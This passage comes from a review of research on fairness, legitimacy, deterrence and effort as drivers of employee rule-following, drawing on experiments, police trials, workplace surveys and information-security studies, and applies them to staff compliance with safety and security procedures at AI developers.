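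Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that a vote may matter mainly when a person's best choice depends on what others will do, as it did in the cooperation game but not in the adding task. In a 2014 experiment by Mellizo, Carpenter and Matthews, where each person's pay depended partly on how others performed, voting did raise output.

If that is right, voting should help more with some safety rules than with others. An engineer who reports a failed test while other teams quietly rerun theirs is much like a player who cooperates with a defector. She would want to know that the other teams had accepted the rule too. Keeping a password private is more like the adding task, because her effort is still useful when a colleague is careless. But this is a guess from a handful of experiments that also differed in other ways.

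Two results of the Brown experiment should worry a company that hopes to solve its compliance problem with a vote. The people who opposed the fine, whose compliance would be hardest to get, were initially no more cooperative when their own group had chosen it. And 47% of the students voted against a fine that could have made everybody better off, so staff who are allowed to vote on a safety threshold may reject it.

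### The cost of control

Economists have also tested the idea that control makes people less willing to cooperate. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave points to a participant acting as a worker, who could pass some to an employer, who received double. The employer first chose whether to impose a minimum transfer. Workers passed on less, on average, when the employer imposed one. Falk and Kosfeld attribute this to the workers feeling mistrusted.

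Later results are weaker. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated parts of the experiment four times with 476 participants. The hidden costs were mostly small and usually didn't cancel out what employers gained from control.

How an employer imposes control also seems to matter. Other researchers reproduced the hidden cost in a setting where the two sides had an informal agreement, but it disappeared when the minimum bound both of them. In related experiments, a minimum both sides had agreed on often did no harm. These results give some support to the idea that staff will resent access logs less if the logs also cover executives.

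The game is a poor model of security at an AI developer in two respects. An employer in the experiment had no reason to impose a minimum except doubt about the worker, while a company that isolates its test machines can cite the threat of outside attackers. Workers also could not evade the minimum, whereas staff can get around many workplace controls. We would learn more about workarounds from an experiment in which workers could evade the control.

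### Two police departments

Researchers have run larger trials in police forces, with consequences outside the laboratory. *Can You Build a Better Cop?* (Owens, Weisburd and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in which supervisors in the Seattle Police Department met with randomly chosen officers. The supervisor discussed one of the officer's recent encounters with the public, listening and showing the respect that the department wanted officers to show citizens. The supervisor also encouraged the officer to slow down and think about how they handled such encounters.

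Afterwards, these officers were less likely than comparable colleagues to resolve an incident with an arrest or to be involved in a use of force. They seemed as active in the community as before, so they hadn't just stopped doing their jobs.

This is probably the most relevant trial for an employer, because supervisors changed how they treated staff and researchers measured what the staff then did. But an arrest can be proper, so fewer arrests don't show that officers followed rules more closely. The comparison officers had no such meeting, so the effect could have come from spending an hour thinking about their work, which a brusque supervisor might also have prompted. A trial comparing respectful meetings with brusque ones would separate the effect of respect from the effect of reflection, but it would be hard to persuade a police department to run one.

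The Chicago police department taught officers to treat the public fairly, which is different from treating the officers fairly. It trained them in groups over several years, so researchers could compare officers who had taken the course with those still waiting for it. Wood, Tyler and Papachristos (2020), in *Procedural justice training reduces police use of force and complaints against officers*, analysed records on 8,480 officers. They reported that complaints fell by 10% and use of force by 6.4% over two years.

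The researchers later reanalysed the data with the economists Jonathan Roth and Pedro Sant'Anna, because a subtle statistical problem had inflated the original estimates. Most of the new estimates still suggested a benefit, but their ranges of uncertainty typically included zero or very small effects. They now found suggestive evidence that training had reduced the use of force, but no statistically significant evidence that it had reduced complaints.

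The correction shows how easily an effect of this size can appear or disappear depending on the method of analysis, even with thousands of officers and official records, though it doesn't show that the training failed. Greenberg's comparison of three factories warrants even more caution, especially because the company had the recordings of his two meetings destroyed.

### Duration and stakes

The table lists the conclusions supported by the experiments on particular features of a process. It leaves out the two police programmes because each combined several features.

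| Feature of the process | Effect | Period covered | Stakes for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and considerate explanation | More stated acceptance of a ban | Minutes | Smoking at work |
| Full and considerate explanation | Less theft, with one factory per treatment | Ten weeks | 15% of pay |
| Voice before the decision | Higher fairness ratings | One session | A work goal in a laboratory |
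| Voice after the decision | A smaller rise in fairness ratings | One session | A work goal in a laboratory |
| Choosing a shared rule by vote | More cooperation among the rule's supporters | Ten rounds | At most 60 cents a round |
| Choosing a pay formula by vote | No clear effect on work done | 20 minutes | A few pounds |
| No imposed minimum | More generous transfers, but the size varies between experiments | One session | Small sums |

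Explanation has the best evidence of changing people's behaviour when a decision really hurts them, but that evidence comes mainly from one company in one difficult period. The company cut pay only once, so nobody knows whether staff would have accepted a second cut as readily after a second heartfelt speech. This matters because a developer under commercial pressure may have to overrule its testers many times a year.

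The stakes limit the voting results in a similar way. In the cooperation game, a player who cooperated with a defector lost 60 cents compared with defecting. A rise of 13 or 14 percentage points with so little at stake is weak evidence of how an engineer would act if she might lose a bonus or her manager's support.

None of these experiments varied whether people could appeal a decision, so they provide no evidence for correctability, which looks important for a disputed safety test. They also provide little evidence about escalation, because they mostly measured whether people refrained from acts such as stealing or exploiting a partner. An engineer with 9 successes in an unopened log has to report bad news that nobody asked for, and none of the experiments tested whether fair treatment makes people do that.

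## Surveys of employees on fairness and rule following

Surveys can cover thousands of people who have worked under real rules for years, which few experiments can do. Researchers ask employees how fairly their employer treats them, whether its rules deserve obedience and how often they follow them, and then check whether the answers are correlated. Surveys have found strong correlations in some workplaces and almost none in others, perhaps partly because they measured compliance differently.

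### Legitimacy compared with detection and punishment

Tyler and the management scholar Steven Blader compared two models of why employees follow rules in a pair of surveys published in 2005, which they describe in an article for New York University's Stern School of Business. In the command-and-control model, employees respond to the chance that someone will notice what they do and to the reward or penalty that follows. In the self-regulatory model, they follow rules because they see those in charge as legitimate and share the company's moral values. Command and control corresponds to the expected penalty P in the earlier inequality, and self-regulation to felt obligation O.

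The first survey covered 540 employees in an American division of a multinational bank, from clerks to managers. They had worked there for 13 years on average and earned about $84,000. On a scale from "never" to "very often", they reported three kinds of behaviour:

- compliance, or how often they followed their supervisor's policies
- deference, or how often they followed policies even when nobody would know
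- rule breaking, or how often they neglected work rules or instructions

The surveys use the term "deference" for voluntary compliance. To measure legitimacy, Tyler and Blader asked whether people agreed with statements such as "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". To measure command and control, they asked how closely supervisors watched whether employees followed the rules and how much it would hurt employees to be caught breaking them. They also multiplied these two answers, as in Makkai and Braithwaite's formula.

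In the first survey, at a bank, legitimacy and shared values predicted rule following better than detection and penalties did. The bankers had rated their own behaviour, so the second survey added ratings by supervisors. That survey covered 4,430 employees across the United States and 831 supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*.

This time the results were mixed. Legitimacy and shared values were again related to all three behaviours, legitimacy somewhat more strongly. But the expectation of detection was also related to all three, and expected penalties had a small effect on compliance and rule breaking. As a set, the self-regulatory motives explained deference and rule breaking better than the command-and-control motives did. The command-and-control motives better explained ordinary compliance, a result Tyler and Blader had not predicted.

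The exception makes sense, since deterrence should work best on behaviour that supervisors can see. Deference is much harder to see, so supervisors have trouble rating it, and the evidence on it depends heavily on self-reports.

This comparison also tested only part of the theory. It shows that people who regard their employer as legitimate report following its rules, but they could regard it as legitimate for reasons other than fair process. The results from the bankers also may not apply to staff at AI developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has existed for 13 years, and people who stay that long at a bank have probably come to accept its rules.

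### What "explaining variance" means

Researchers often compare such models by how much of the variance in behaviour each one explains. Variance measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If we guess the average for everyone, we will be wrong about most people. If we know how legitimate each person considers the company, our guesses should improve. The share of variance explained is

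1 − (squared errors using the predictors ÷ squared errors using the average)

Suppose the squared errors add up to 100 when we predict from the average and 73 when we predict from legitimacy. Legitimacy then explains 27% of the variance. One set of variables explains more of the variance than another if its predictions have a smaller total squared error.

This doesn't show which motive a company could do without. Suppose every engineer knows that the company logs all access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and would dismiss anyone who copied them. Expected punishment is then the same for everyone, so it can't explain differences in their behavior. But turning off the logs might still change what many of them do.

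Tyler cites an estimate from his earlier work with Blader that incentives at work account for about 10% of the variance in employee behaviour. Incentives could still be very important where everyone faces the same ones, without explaining much of the variance. Tyler (2014) accepts a similar point about business crime in *Reducing corporate criminality*, since nobody knows how much fraud companies would commit without the risk of punishment.

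If all the staff at one developer go through the same release review, their views of its fairness may differ too little to predict much about who follows safety rules, even if a less fair review would greatly reduce compliance. A survey comparing several developers would be more informative.

### Police officers and soldiers

Tyler, Callahan and Frost (2007), in *Armed, and Dangerous (?)*, surveyed 419 people who work under strict rules but often without supervision: 119 federal agents, 90 officers from a large city's police force and 210 American soldiers serving in Iraq. The table gives standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.34 means that someone one standard deviation higher on legitimacy scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the behaviour, with the other factors held constant. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

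| Predictor | Officers and agents: following rules | Officers and agents: deference | Soldiers: following rules | Soldiers: deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Shared moral values | (0.14) | 0.24 | (0.01) | 0.15 |
| Rewards and penalties | (−0.05) | (−0.02) | (0.09) | 0.18 |
| Variance explained, including age, education and similar factors | 12% | 27% | 41% | 49% |

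Perceived fairness predicted legitimacy, with a coefficient of 0.24 among officers and agents and 0.39 among soldiers. Pay, the favourability of outcomes and the fairness of outcomes did not predict legitimacy. Perceived fairness also predicted shared moral values, with coefficients of 0.29 among officers and agents and 0.42 among soldiers.

Multiplying along each route gives a rough size for the whole chain from fairness to deference:

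officers and agents: (0.24 × 0.34) + (0.29 × 0.24) ≈ 0.15

soldiers: (0.39 × 0.56) + (0.42 × 0.15) ≈ 0.28

If every link is causal, an average officer who came to see the organisation as one standard deviation fairer would move from the 50th to about the 56th percentile for deference, and an average soldier to about the 61st. These changes are modest, and much smaller than a reader might expect from the coefficients for legitimacy alone.

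The lower figure is probably the better guide for AI developers. Of the officers and agents, 59% had a college degree, compared with 11% of the soldiers, and the more educated officers reported less rule following. Tyler, Callahan and Frost instead suggest that the gap exists because soldiers face the problem of controlling their own use of violence most directly, but they acknowledge that the groups differ in many ways.

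The comparison was somewhat biased against punishment. The questions about rewards and penalties covered how much performance affected pay and what would happen to someone caught breaking a rule. None covered how likely that person was to be caught, which is the D in Makkai and Braithwaite's formula and the factor that mattered most in Tyler and Blader's second survey. Among soldiers, answers to the four questions were also less consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.66 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.94 for the twelve questions on legitimacy. Random error at these levels would weaken correlations by about 19% for rewards and penalties but only 3% for legitimacy.

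The way Tyler, Callahan and Frost measured legitimacy is a more serious problem for AI safety. People scored higher if they agreed that employees should accept a supervisor's decision even when they think it is wrong, or that people should usually defer to a supervisor even when they could ask someone else to change the decision. The measure of deference included following policies without questioning them.

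The survey is better evidence about obedience to supervisors than about compliance with safety rules that sometimes require staff to overrule or bypass a supervisor. If the engineer's team lead told her to forget the 9 successes and she took the matter to someone above him, she would be following the escalation norm but would score low on some of these questions. Staff who scored very high might follow password rules very well, yet very few of them might be willing to stop a launch.

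Tyler, Callahan and Frost also did not separate rules about working conditions from rules about how to treat civilians. Staff at an AI developer could follow expense rules carefully but be careless about evaluation gates, and a general question about following policies would not reveal this.

In the survey, respectful treatment by immediate superiors was the strongest predictor of overall perceived fairness in both groups, after accounting for the fairness of outcomes. Neutral, fact-based decisions by the organisation came next. A well-designed review board may therefore do little to make an engineer feel fairly treated if her own manager treats her with contempt.

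Trinkner, Tyler and Goff reported in 2016 that officers in a large city's police department who saw the department as fair felt more obliged to obey their supervisors and were less cynical about the communities they policed.

### Managers who carry out head-office decisions

The surveys described above asked about rules in general, but an AI developer also needs teams to accept particular decisions that hurt them. In 1993 the management researchers Chan Kim and Renée Mauborgne studied a similar situation among managers of multinational companies' subsidiaries. According to Tyler's summary, the managers' view of the procedure's fairness influenced their willingness to accept head office's strategic decisions.

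A subsidiary may have to give up a profitable local product for the good of the whole company, much as a product team may have to delay a release because of a risk mostly to outsiders. In both cases, the people who carry out the decision know their own business better than those who made it, and can often stall. The study therefore gives some reason to think that a product manager would accept a delay more readily after a fair review.

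Evidence about how managers carry out head office decisions is less informative about the engineer. Head office has already announced its decision and can ask managers how the work is going, but nobody has asked the engineer about a second failed test. A manager who carries out decisions loyally might also carry out a decision to launch too early.

Broader reviews of research on workplace fairness leave the same gap. A 2001 meta-analysis by Colquitt and colleagues combined 183 studies, but it mainly examined outcomes such as job satisfaction, commitment to the employer, helpfulness and job performance. An employee can be satisfied, helpful and good at her job while quietly rerunning a failed test, so even strong correlations with these outcomes would be little evidence about whether staff comply with evaluation gates.

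### Written rules and consistent enforcement

Consistency is one of the standard criteria for a fair procedure, and a company can do more about it than about a manager's warmth. In *Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following*, Borry, DeHart-Davis and colleagues (2018) used two experiments with hypothetical cases and a survey of local government staff to test whether people follow rules more when the rules are consistent and when they are written down.

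In the larger experiment, 150 public works managers considered a rule that required them to suspend, without pay, any employee who was late four times in a pay period without an excuse. The researchers randomly varied whether the rule was written and whether the organisation applied it consistently. These percentages of managers said they would follow it:

| | Applied inconsistently | Applied consistently |
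|---|---|---|
| Unwritten rule | 34% | 66% |
| Written rule | 81% | 97% |

An earlier experiment with 74 public administration students varied only whether the rule was written, and had a similar result. When the rule was written, 68% said they would suspend the employee, compared with 36% when it was unwritten.

The differences are large, but it is easier to say you would enforce a rule in a made-up case than to enforce it in practice. The managers were also deciding whether to punish someone else, so following the rule meant little more for them than an awkward conversation, whereas an engineer who reports a failed test delays her own team's work. Some managers may also have followed the written rule because ignoring it could expose them to a lawsuit, a motive closer to deterrence than to legitimacy.

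The links were much weaker in the survey, which drew 713 usable responses from a town and a mental health department. Employees' attitudes to following rules correlated at 0.15 with how many workplace rules were written and at 0.21 with how many were consistently applied. Consistency alone explained about 4% of the variance in attitudes. It was associated with better attitudes only where many or all of the rules were written, perhaps because people need a written rule to tell whether managers are making exceptions.

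Borry and colleagues think consistency matters because employees judge what is acceptable by what their colleagues get away with, and they attribute its effect to this more than to fairness. If the company launched a model last quarter despite a failed test, the engineer may conclude that the threshold of 2 in 200 is optional, whether or not she thinks the exception was unfair. Under either explanation, the company should write down who may grant exceptions and on what grounds, since an undocumented exception looks to everyone else like permission to ignore the rule.

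### When fairness predicted little

Two studies of corporate compliance with government rules found much less support for the theory. In Makkai and Braithwaite's study of Australian nursing homes, inspectors rated each home on 31 standards of care, then rated it again, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The compliance ratings therefore came from inspectors rather than from the homes themselves, and independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed closely.

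Fairness predicted how satisfied the homes' managers were with the regulatory system (correlation 0.54), but it did not significantly predict whether their homes improved. Each extra point on a ten-point fairness scale went with only 0.15 more standards met (standard error 0.20). The data are compatible with homes at the top of the scale gaining anywhere from about two fewer standards to about five more than homes at the bottom, so a useful effect remains possible. But a company that measured only satisfaction would have concluded that its fair process was working well.

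Deterrence predicted improvement no better than fairness did. Tyler has cited related work by Braithwaite and Makkai as evidence that punishment has little influence on business compliance, but in this analysis fairness had no clear influence either. Only praise predicted improvement. Homes improved by about 1.5 more standards for each standard deviation increase in how much their inspectors reported praising good work.

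The exception was control, or having a say that counts. Makkai and Braithwaite had expected this after watching 58 inspections, which makes it more convincing than a lone significant result would usually be. Managers with more say might just have talked inspectors into better ratings, but the close agreement between independent inspectors makes this less likely. The lack of an effect for impartiality may also mean little, because 84% of managers agreed that inspectors had shown no bias against them, so their answers varied too little to predict much.

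In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018) asked American professionals with environmental duties how likely they would be to do what a manager did in short scenarios. In some, the manager ignored a regulator's order, mislabelled hazardous waste or released toxic waste into a waterway. In others, the manager did more than the law required. About 12% of the people they could reach took part.

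Rorie and colleagues tested 38 links between attitudes to fairness or legitimacy and a particular behaviour. Four were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. Three of the four concerned ignoring the regulator's order. The researchers infer that fairness matters when managers deal directly with a regulator and much less when they don't. This inference is plausible, but they made it after seeing the results.

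It was also a weak test of fair treatment, because it measured whether respondents thought regulators should listen to people and treat them consistently, not how regulators had actually treated them. Most people would endorse those principles, whether or not they had been treated fairly themselves.

Instructions from a supervisor had a more consistent effect. Respondents were more willing to ignore an order or mislabel waste when a supervisor had told the manager in the scenario to do so than when the manager gave the instruction. They were also more willing to exceed the legal requirements when a supervisor asked. If staff at AI developers react similarly, a team lead's instruction to "just run it again" could outweigh much of their general respect for the safety framework.

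### Does fairness cause compliance?

In most of these surveys, people answered questions about fairness and about their own behaviour in the same questionnaire on the same day. This leads to shared-method bias. Someone who is in a good mood, or who tends to agree with survey statements, may give high answers to both sets of questions. If these influences account for 20% of the variance in each set of answers, the two sets will have a correlation of 0.20 even if fairness and compliance are unrelated. The correlation for consistency in Borry and colleagues' survey is about that size.

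Similar wording makes this worse. In the survey of soldiers and police, one legitimacy question asked whether it is wrong to ignore a supervisor's decision even if you can get away with it. One deference question asked how often people follow policies when nobody will know. Someone who answers "yes" to the first would look inconsistent answering "never" to the second, so part of the correlation may just come from people trying to keep their answers consistent.

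Relying on self-reported compliance can make the link between fairness and compliance look weaker or stronger than it is. If everyone exaggerates by the same amount, the average rises but the correlations stay the same. If nearly everyone claims to follow the rules, the answers bunch at the top of the scale and a real link can look weak. But if the people who exaggerate their compliance most also overstate how fair their employer is, the link will look too strong. In the police and military survey, supervisors encouraged people to take part, which may have attracted more loyal employees, although the answers were anonymous.

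Reverse causation usually makes the effect of fairness look larger than it is. Committed employees may judge their managers more forgivingly, and managers may treat people who follow the rules with more respect. In the second case, employees would be right that their managers treat them fairly, but the fair treatment would result from their compliance. But if a company gives long, careful hearings mainly to people suspected of breaking rules, fair process could appear to go with worse compliance.

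People who think the police act fairly also say they obey the law more. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that researchers had not established that fair treatment by the police causes people to obey the law.

Tyler, Callahan and Frost had accepted part of this criticism ten years earlier, writing that data from a single point in time allow only tentative conclusions about causes. They defended self-reports by citing research in which employees' own accounts of their performance led to findings similar to those from outside measures. They also pointed out that Tyler and Blader's work with supervisor ratings had supported the role of values.

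This is a reasonable answer to the concern about shared-method bias, at least for behaviour that supervisors can see. It doesn't rule out reverse causation, because a supervisor who rates someone as obedient may also treat that person better. Makkai and Braithwaite's study doesn't settle the direction of causation either, even though it covered two rounds of inspections. They asked managers about most aspects of fairness only after the second inspection, when a manager whose nursing home had improved might have looked back on the inspectors more kindly.

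The evidence also seems to weaken as the measure of compliance becomes more independent. Fairness and legitimacy predicted compliance best when soldiers described their own conduct, while overall fairness had no clear effect when trained inspectors rated nursing homes. The settings differ greatly, and a government inspector is not an employer, so this comparison can't show how much of the link is due to self-report bias. But it is a good reason to treat the soldiers' figures as an upper estimate. Randomised trials can establish the direction of causation, though few have measured whether employees follow burdensome rules.

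An AI developer could get better evidence from its own records. It could anonymously survey each team on how fair recent release reviews were, then count how many failed tests the team reported on the day of the failure over the next six months. The two measures would come from different sources, and the fairness ratings would come first. Better-run teams might still do well on both, and the records would not include doubts that engineers never wrote down.

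## Studies of why staff follow or avoid security procedures

Information-security rules cover passwords, file transfers and access to systems, so they are closer to AI developers' security procedures than the rules in most employee surveys are. When researchers ask staff why they break these rules, staff mostly cite the effort of following them. A few studies address fairness directly, but several of them concern aggrieved employees who misuse their employer's computers, rather than staff who take shortcuts to finish their work.

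### A limited budget of effort

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two major companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended largely on how they expected compliance to burden or benefit them personally. Beautement and colleagues argue that people put up with security rules only until the effort reaches a threshold. They call the effort people will make before that point the compliance budget, and advise companies to use it where compliance matters most.

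The earlier inequality, O + P > C, treats each rule separately. If staff have a limited budget for effort, the effort spent on one rule also affects compliance with the others. Suppose the engineer will put up with 30 minutes of security work a day. Logging in to isolated machines takes 10 minutes and moving files through an approved gateway takes 15. If the company then asks her to spend 10 minutes a day documenting her test runs, the total comes to 35 minutes and she will start skipping something. She may well skip whichever step nobody will notice is missing, even if it is the most important one.

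The company could cut the logins from 10 minutes to 4, which would reduce her total from 35 minutes to 29. Or it could treat her so fairly that she becomes willing to spend the full 35 minutes. Either would work here, but the next new rule would take her over the larger budget too. These figures are invented, and 17 interviews can't show how large anyone's budget is or whether fair treatment increases it.

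### Workarounds by people who want to be secure

In *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analysed 118 interviews with staff of a large multinational company in Britain and the United States, who worked in areas such as customer service, finance and network maintenance. All understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many still broke the rules, for the reasons listed in the table.

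| Problem | Staff who mentioned it | Example of a workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocked the task | 53 | Asking a sender to disguise a file's type so that it would get through |
| Following the rule slowed the work | 47 | Moving files on an unencrypted memory stick |
| IT support or access set-up was slow | 38 | Using a colleague's login |
| There were too many passwords | 37 | Writing them down |
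| Staff couldn't get information they needed in time | 28 | Letting a colleague into an absent employee's email |

Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the practices staff devise, out of sight of the security department, when they care about security but think they can't follow the official policy. One employee who used an unencrypted USB stick deleted the files from it afterwards as a precaution. The employee also mentioned not having an encrypted stick, so the company could have removed one obstacle by providing one.

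Delays in getting access are probably the most relevant problem for an AI developer. One interviewee described a new team member who used other people's logins for about four months while he waited for access to the systems he needed. If a researcher at an AI developer did this to reach a test machine, the access log would record the wrong name. This would also weaken deterrence, because the company relies on the log to find out who did what.

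These interviews have some biases. The participants answered an invitation in a company newsletter, encouraged by the head of information security, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. People who break a rule also have a reason to blame the rule. The interviewers didn't encourage anyone to confess, so the counts of breaches may be too low. The details of the four-month wait and the missing memory stick are more convincing than the staff's general statements about how much they cared about security.

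In the interviews, 57 people said they learned security rules through discussion with their manager or colleagues, and 29 said managers controlled access to data. But the three managers who took part had received no security training, and one of them was passing on personal beliefs about security rather than company policy. A team could therefore break company rules without knowing it.

Staff also complained that the company didn't listen. Eight said it had ignored the security concerns they reported, and another 13 saw no attempt to improve matters. One had objected that a contractor was given a laptop that still held a director's files. Kirlappos and colleagues think this lack of response made staff feel justified in handling security their own way. That is a procedural justice explanation, since the staff lacked voice. However, far fewer people mentioned being ignored than mentioned delays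 and blocked tasks.

### The size of each influence

In *Seeing the forest and the trees*, Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy (2017) combined 25 studies of compliance with security policies. They sorted 105 variables into 17 categories and estimated how strongly each category was related to compliance. The effect sizes are close to correlations, so squaring them gives a rough share of the variance explained. This share is about 10% for the burden of complying and 25 to 30% for personal ethics.

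Some studies covered security policy in general, and others covered a specific subject such as backups or internet use. The table shows the results most relevant to fairness and to competing explanations for compliance. A dash means there were too few data to compare the two kinds of study.

| Predictor of compliance | All studies | General policy | Specific policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to complying | 0.57 | – | – |
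| Personal norms and ethics | 0.54 | – | – |
| What people important to the employee expect | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Top management's commitment | 0.47 | – | – |
| Chance of detection | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Cost of complying, such as effort | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.37 |
| Support from the organisation | 0.33 | – | – |
| Severity of punishment | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Rewards | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.15 |
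| Fairness | No category | – | – |

Fairness is not one of the categories, probably because too few studies had measured it. Each category needed at least three papers, and only two of the papers have "justice" in their titles. The nearest category is organisational support, meaning whether employees think the company values their work and cares about their well-being. This is close to the idea that fair treatment shows people their standing in the group. Organisational support predicted compliance about as well as the burden of complying did, but the results varied a lot from study to study.

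The order of the table does not show that values matter more than effort. Most of the studies measured intentions, and an employee who says complying is a good idea will naturally also say she intends to comply. Only five measured what Cram and colleagues call actual compliance, which meant employees saying they already complied. Effort may also affect compliance partly by changing attitudes, because people come to dislike rules that waste their time.

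When researchers asked about security policy in general, compliance was much more strongly related to other people's expectations than to the effort of complying. When they asked about specific policies, effort had the stronger relationship, because the figure for expectations fell to 0.20 while the figure for effort hardly changed. It is easy to agree that a good colleague follows security policy, but a specific task such as making a backup takes time. The rules that matter at an AI developer are mostly specific, so effort may matter more there than it did across all the studies. The two groups of studies covered different people and workplaces, which could also explain the gap.

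*Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security Context* applies a stricter test to 14 factors, based on whether each effect is reliably above a given size. Only attitude and perceived usefulness had effects reliably above 0.3. The burden of complying, other people's expectations, and the certainty and severity of punishment had effects reliably above only 0.1. On this evidence, all of these influences are probably real, but their exact ranking is not very reliable.

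### Studies that measured fairness

In *Designing electronic use policies to enhance employee perceptions of fairness*, Henle, Kohut and Booth (2009) studied a rule restricting personal use of the internet and email at work. They tested whether the rule's design affected how fair employees thought it was, and whether perceived fairness in turn affected their behaviour.

In one experiment, 284 business students each read a version of a made-up company's policy and rated its fairness on a seven-point scale. They gave about 4.8 to policies with fixed penalties and 4.3 to policies that left the penalty to managers. They rated policies with a right of appeal to higher management fairer (4.8) than policies with no appeal (4.5). Policies with an appeal to colleagues scored 4.7, which was not clearly different from either. This is evidence that a right of appeal makes a policy seem fairer, though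 the students were rating policies that would never apply to them.

Henle and colleagues then surveyed 113 employees who were taking an MBA course. The employees described their own company's policy and reported how often they did things like send personal email or read the news at work. They again saw policies with fixed penalties and appeals as fairer, but those who thought their policy was fair broke it about as often as everyone else (the correlation was −0.07). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.25 and 0.12, so a modest benefit remains possible.

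The survey also measured fairness narrowly. Henle and colleagues had dropped the questions about whether employees could express their views on the policy or appeal against decisions. The survey therefore hardly measured whether employees had a say that counted, which was the only part of fairness that predicted compliance in the Australian nursing homes. The rule was also unusual because it asked people to give up something pleasant rather than do something tedious.

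Monitoring was the only feature of the policies that did predict behaviour. Employees whose companies periodically checked everyone's use, not just suspects' use, reported less personal use. They didn't regard the policy as less fair, and neither did 129 students in another experiment. This is some evidence against Tyler's argument that monitoring turns staff against their employer. Posey, Bennett and colleagues (2011), in *When computer monitoring backfires*, argue that monitoring can increase harmful behaviour when it invades employees' privacy. Both could be right, and staff at an AI developer would probably object less to a log of who opened the model's weights than to a manager reading their messages.

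How a company introduces a rule may also matter. *Leveraging fairness and reactance theories to deter reactive computer abuse* (Lowry, Posey and colleagues, 2015) examined how 553 professionals reacted to stricter security policies. Reactive computer abuse here means misusing computers in retaliation for the new rules. People who thought the company had explained the change adequately felt less restricted by it and trusted the company more, and those with more trust were less prone to retaliate. People who had advance notice rated the explanation better. The certainty, severity and speed of punishment had no significant influence.

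This fits Greenberg's finding that workers stole less after a full explanation of their pay cut. But reverse causation is possible here too, and employees retaliate much less often than they take shortcuts. An explanation might stop an employee from damaging files out of spite but not make her more willing to wait four months for a login.

Willison, Warkentin and Johnston (2016), in *Examining the influence of disgruntlement on computer abuse intentions*, asked 968 American professionals to read four short scenarios each, in which an employee of a financial company steals a supervisor's password to read colleagues' evaluations. The researchers varied whether the company had treated him unfairly, how likely and severe punishment was, and how he excused himself. Participants then said how likely they would be to do the same, so the study measured only intentions.

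Unfair procedures made people slightly more willing to steal the password. Unfair rewards had no clear effect once the analysis included punishment and excuses. A high chance of punishment offset the effect of unfair procedures, but severe punishment did no better than mild. Excuses strengthened the effect of unfair procedures, especially the thought that past good conduct had earned the employee some credit. All the factors together changed intentions by only 5.8%.

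The unfairness in these scenarios was in how the company evaluated its staff, not in the password rule. If the result holds outside scenarios, an unfair promotion round could weaken security even at a company where everyone accepts the security rules. Staff might also use the same excuses for smaller breaches. For example, an engineer who has worked three weekends in a row could easily feel that she has earned one unreported rerun.

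The evidence on deterrence is inconsistent. The chance of punishment mattered in the password scenarios but not in Lowry and colleagues' study of retaliation. *Going Beyond Deterrence* (Burns, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), a study of computer abuse by insiders, offers a possible reason. Self-control had a stronger influence than deterrence, which had no direct effect on abuse but changed how strongly instrumental motives, such as personal gain, led to it. Deterrence did not change the effect of expressive motives, such as anger, so punishment may do little to restrain the employees angriest about unfair treatment.

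### Fair process or a better rule

Suppose an AI developer requires approval for every file that leaves an isolated test machine, and approval takes three days. Staff have started photographing their screens instead of waiting. The company could consult them, explain the risk of theft and offer an appeal, or it could cut the approval time to an hour.

If the work can't wait three days, fair process alone will not help. If waiting is possible but irritating, fair process might persuade some staff to wait, though Henle and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a large effect. Faster approval should help in both cases. Nineteen of the staff Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed said they behaved securely because it took very little effort or came with something they did anyway. One expected to clear their desk every evening because the office was moving to shared desks.

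A research review by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, similarly found that making secure behaviour easier was more effective than relying on warnings or punishment. It concluded that companies may need to restructure their rules. The comparison did not include fair process.

None of these studies changed a burdensome rule for some staff and the process behind it for others, so the case for redesign rests on interviews, correlations and common sense. A developer could test it by randomly giving half its teams the faster approval, consulting half the teams in each group about the rule, and then counting the files that staff send out by unofficial routes. Among teams that still wait three days, consultation should reduce the count only if doubts about the rule's legitimacy are part of why staff avoid it. Teams would have to be separate enough not to hear about one another's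 treatment, which may be difficult in a company of a few hundred people.

A company may need fair process to find out which rules to redesign, because the staff who know that a rule causes delays are the ones getting round it, and they have good reason to keep quiet. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a lack of complaints may only mean that staff have found a workaround. They recommend involving staff in the design of security measures and checking afterwards how much work each measure creates.

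Staff shouldn't write the rule alone, though, because someone who understands the threat has to judge whether the easier version still protects the model. The employee who deleted files from an unencrypted stick thought this was safe enough, and the researchers photographing their screens may think the same.

Some rules will remain slow even after every sensible improvement. Isolating a machine, for example, is meant to make it hard to move things on and off. Explanation and advance notice help most with these rules, because the company cannot reduce the effort any further. If the idea of a compliance budget is right, the company can also make staff more willing to follow such rules by dropping pointless password changes and duplicate forms.

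## Stopping work under schedule pressure: evidence from hazardous industries

Most of the security rules in those studies take an employee minutes to follow. Stopping a rocket launch or an aircraft production line can cost millions of dollars a day, and the person who asks for it may have only a worry to go on. Accident investigators have recorded in detail what happened to such requests at NASA and Boeing. Their evidence is biased towards warnings that came true, because they start from a disaster and look back. They don't investigate cases where managers overruled an engineer and nothing went wrong. Surveys of safety climate (workers' shared view of how much safety really counts) also cover ordinary days, but reveal less about any one decision.

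### The night before the Challenger launch

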